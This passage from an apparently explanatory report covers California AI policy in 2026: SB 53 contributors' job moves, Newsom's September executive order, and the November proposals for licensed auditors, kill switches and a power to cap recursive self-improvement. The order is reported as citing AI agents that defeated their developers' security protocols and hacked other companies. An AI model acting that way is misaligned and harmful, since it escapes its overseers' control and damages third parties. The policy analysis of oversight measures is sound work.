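Several contributors changed jobs around the time of the report. Michael Chen moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, joined OpenAI. Cuéllar made the most prominent move. In January, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down as president in July. Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August, according to Dastin (2026) in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Anthropic describes the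 job as leading its policy work and its relations with governments worldwide.

A man who had helped design California's approach was now representing Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates. The report discloses the move and states that he did his part of the work at Carnegie. Anthropic had also backed SB 53 long before it hired him. The overlap is still relevant when judging advice on how far the state should trust AI companies.

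### Stricter proposals in November 2026

By the time the second report appeared, Newsom had already asked for something stronger. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September 2026, cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. It also mentions calls from within the industry to pace development. Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to study four ideas:

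1. Place independent verification organisations (outside auditors that assess AI systems for safety risks) inside the large developers.
2. Have them check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file.
3. Require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works.
4. Widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The California Report had avoided the kill switch as too divisive.

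The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, eight days after Carnegie's report. The governor's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Khari Johnson of CalMatters gave a more detailed list of its recommendations in an article that the Lost Coast Outpost reprinted as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Together they show how far the proposals go beyond current law:

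| Subject | SB 53 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Companies write their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside testing | Companies describe any they use | Mandatory during training, development and deployment, by licensed auditors |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
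| Shutdown | No requirement | Developers show they can shut models down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Automated AI research | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Companies disclose the computing they use for it, and the state can cap recursive self-improvement |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on safety | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |

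In the 2025 approach, a company chose its safety practices and outsiders checked whether it kept to them. The new proposals would make the outside checks compulsory, and companies would no longer set the basic standards. The power to cap recursive self-improvement is a bigger departure, because it would let the state restrict a line of research before it had caused any harm. The proposals keep disclosure and incident reporting alongside the new direct controls.

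This could be the sequence Singer and Phillips-Robins had in mind, with a light law first and firmer rules once there was evidence for them. The timing only partly supports that reading, because the state proposed the next stage before the Office of Emergency Services had published its first annual summary of incidents, which is not required until January 2027. Newsom does not say in his order whether any of the incidents came to light through SB 53. A series of alarming events and the absence of federal action seem to have changed his mind.

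### Singer's part in the third report

Singer's role in this report is the hardest to establish. The Carnegie Endowment says he "helped conceive and draft" it, but neither *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), published in September, nor the November announcement lists him among the expert advisers. The four named are Hadfield, the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

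The two accounts are compatible, since someone can draft a report without sitting on its advisory panel. Carnegie's version is plausible because the report overlaps with *Trust but Verify*, which also calls for more evaluation, better incident reporting and a response to recursive self-improvement. But the public evidence for it comes from Singer's employer, and "helped" could mean anything from writing a few paragraphs to writing most of the text. Singer was probably not the main source of the auditing proposals. Andrew Freedman, a supporter of independent verification, credited Hadfield for them when the report came out.

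### Reactions and the governor-elect's pledge

Most of the published praise comes from *What they are saying* (2026), a naturally one-sided collection from the governor's office. Its contributors include Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. It also welcomed a proposal to count companies as large developers if they invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue.

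Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report excellent but noted that it left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. That is a serious gap, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report suggests that California consider assigning auditors itself, and it would let the state revoke the licences of auditors that lost their independence.

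The limits on recursive self-improvement also need clearer drafting. Bullock read them as a ban, while the governor's office describes a power to set a cap. Freedman expected disputes over cost, timing and state versus federal powers. Industry groups fought even the much lighter SB 53, so they will probably resist these proposals too. However, Anthropic's first response, from Cuéllar, was friendly. He said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation.

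None of the proposals is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement in that pledge. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.
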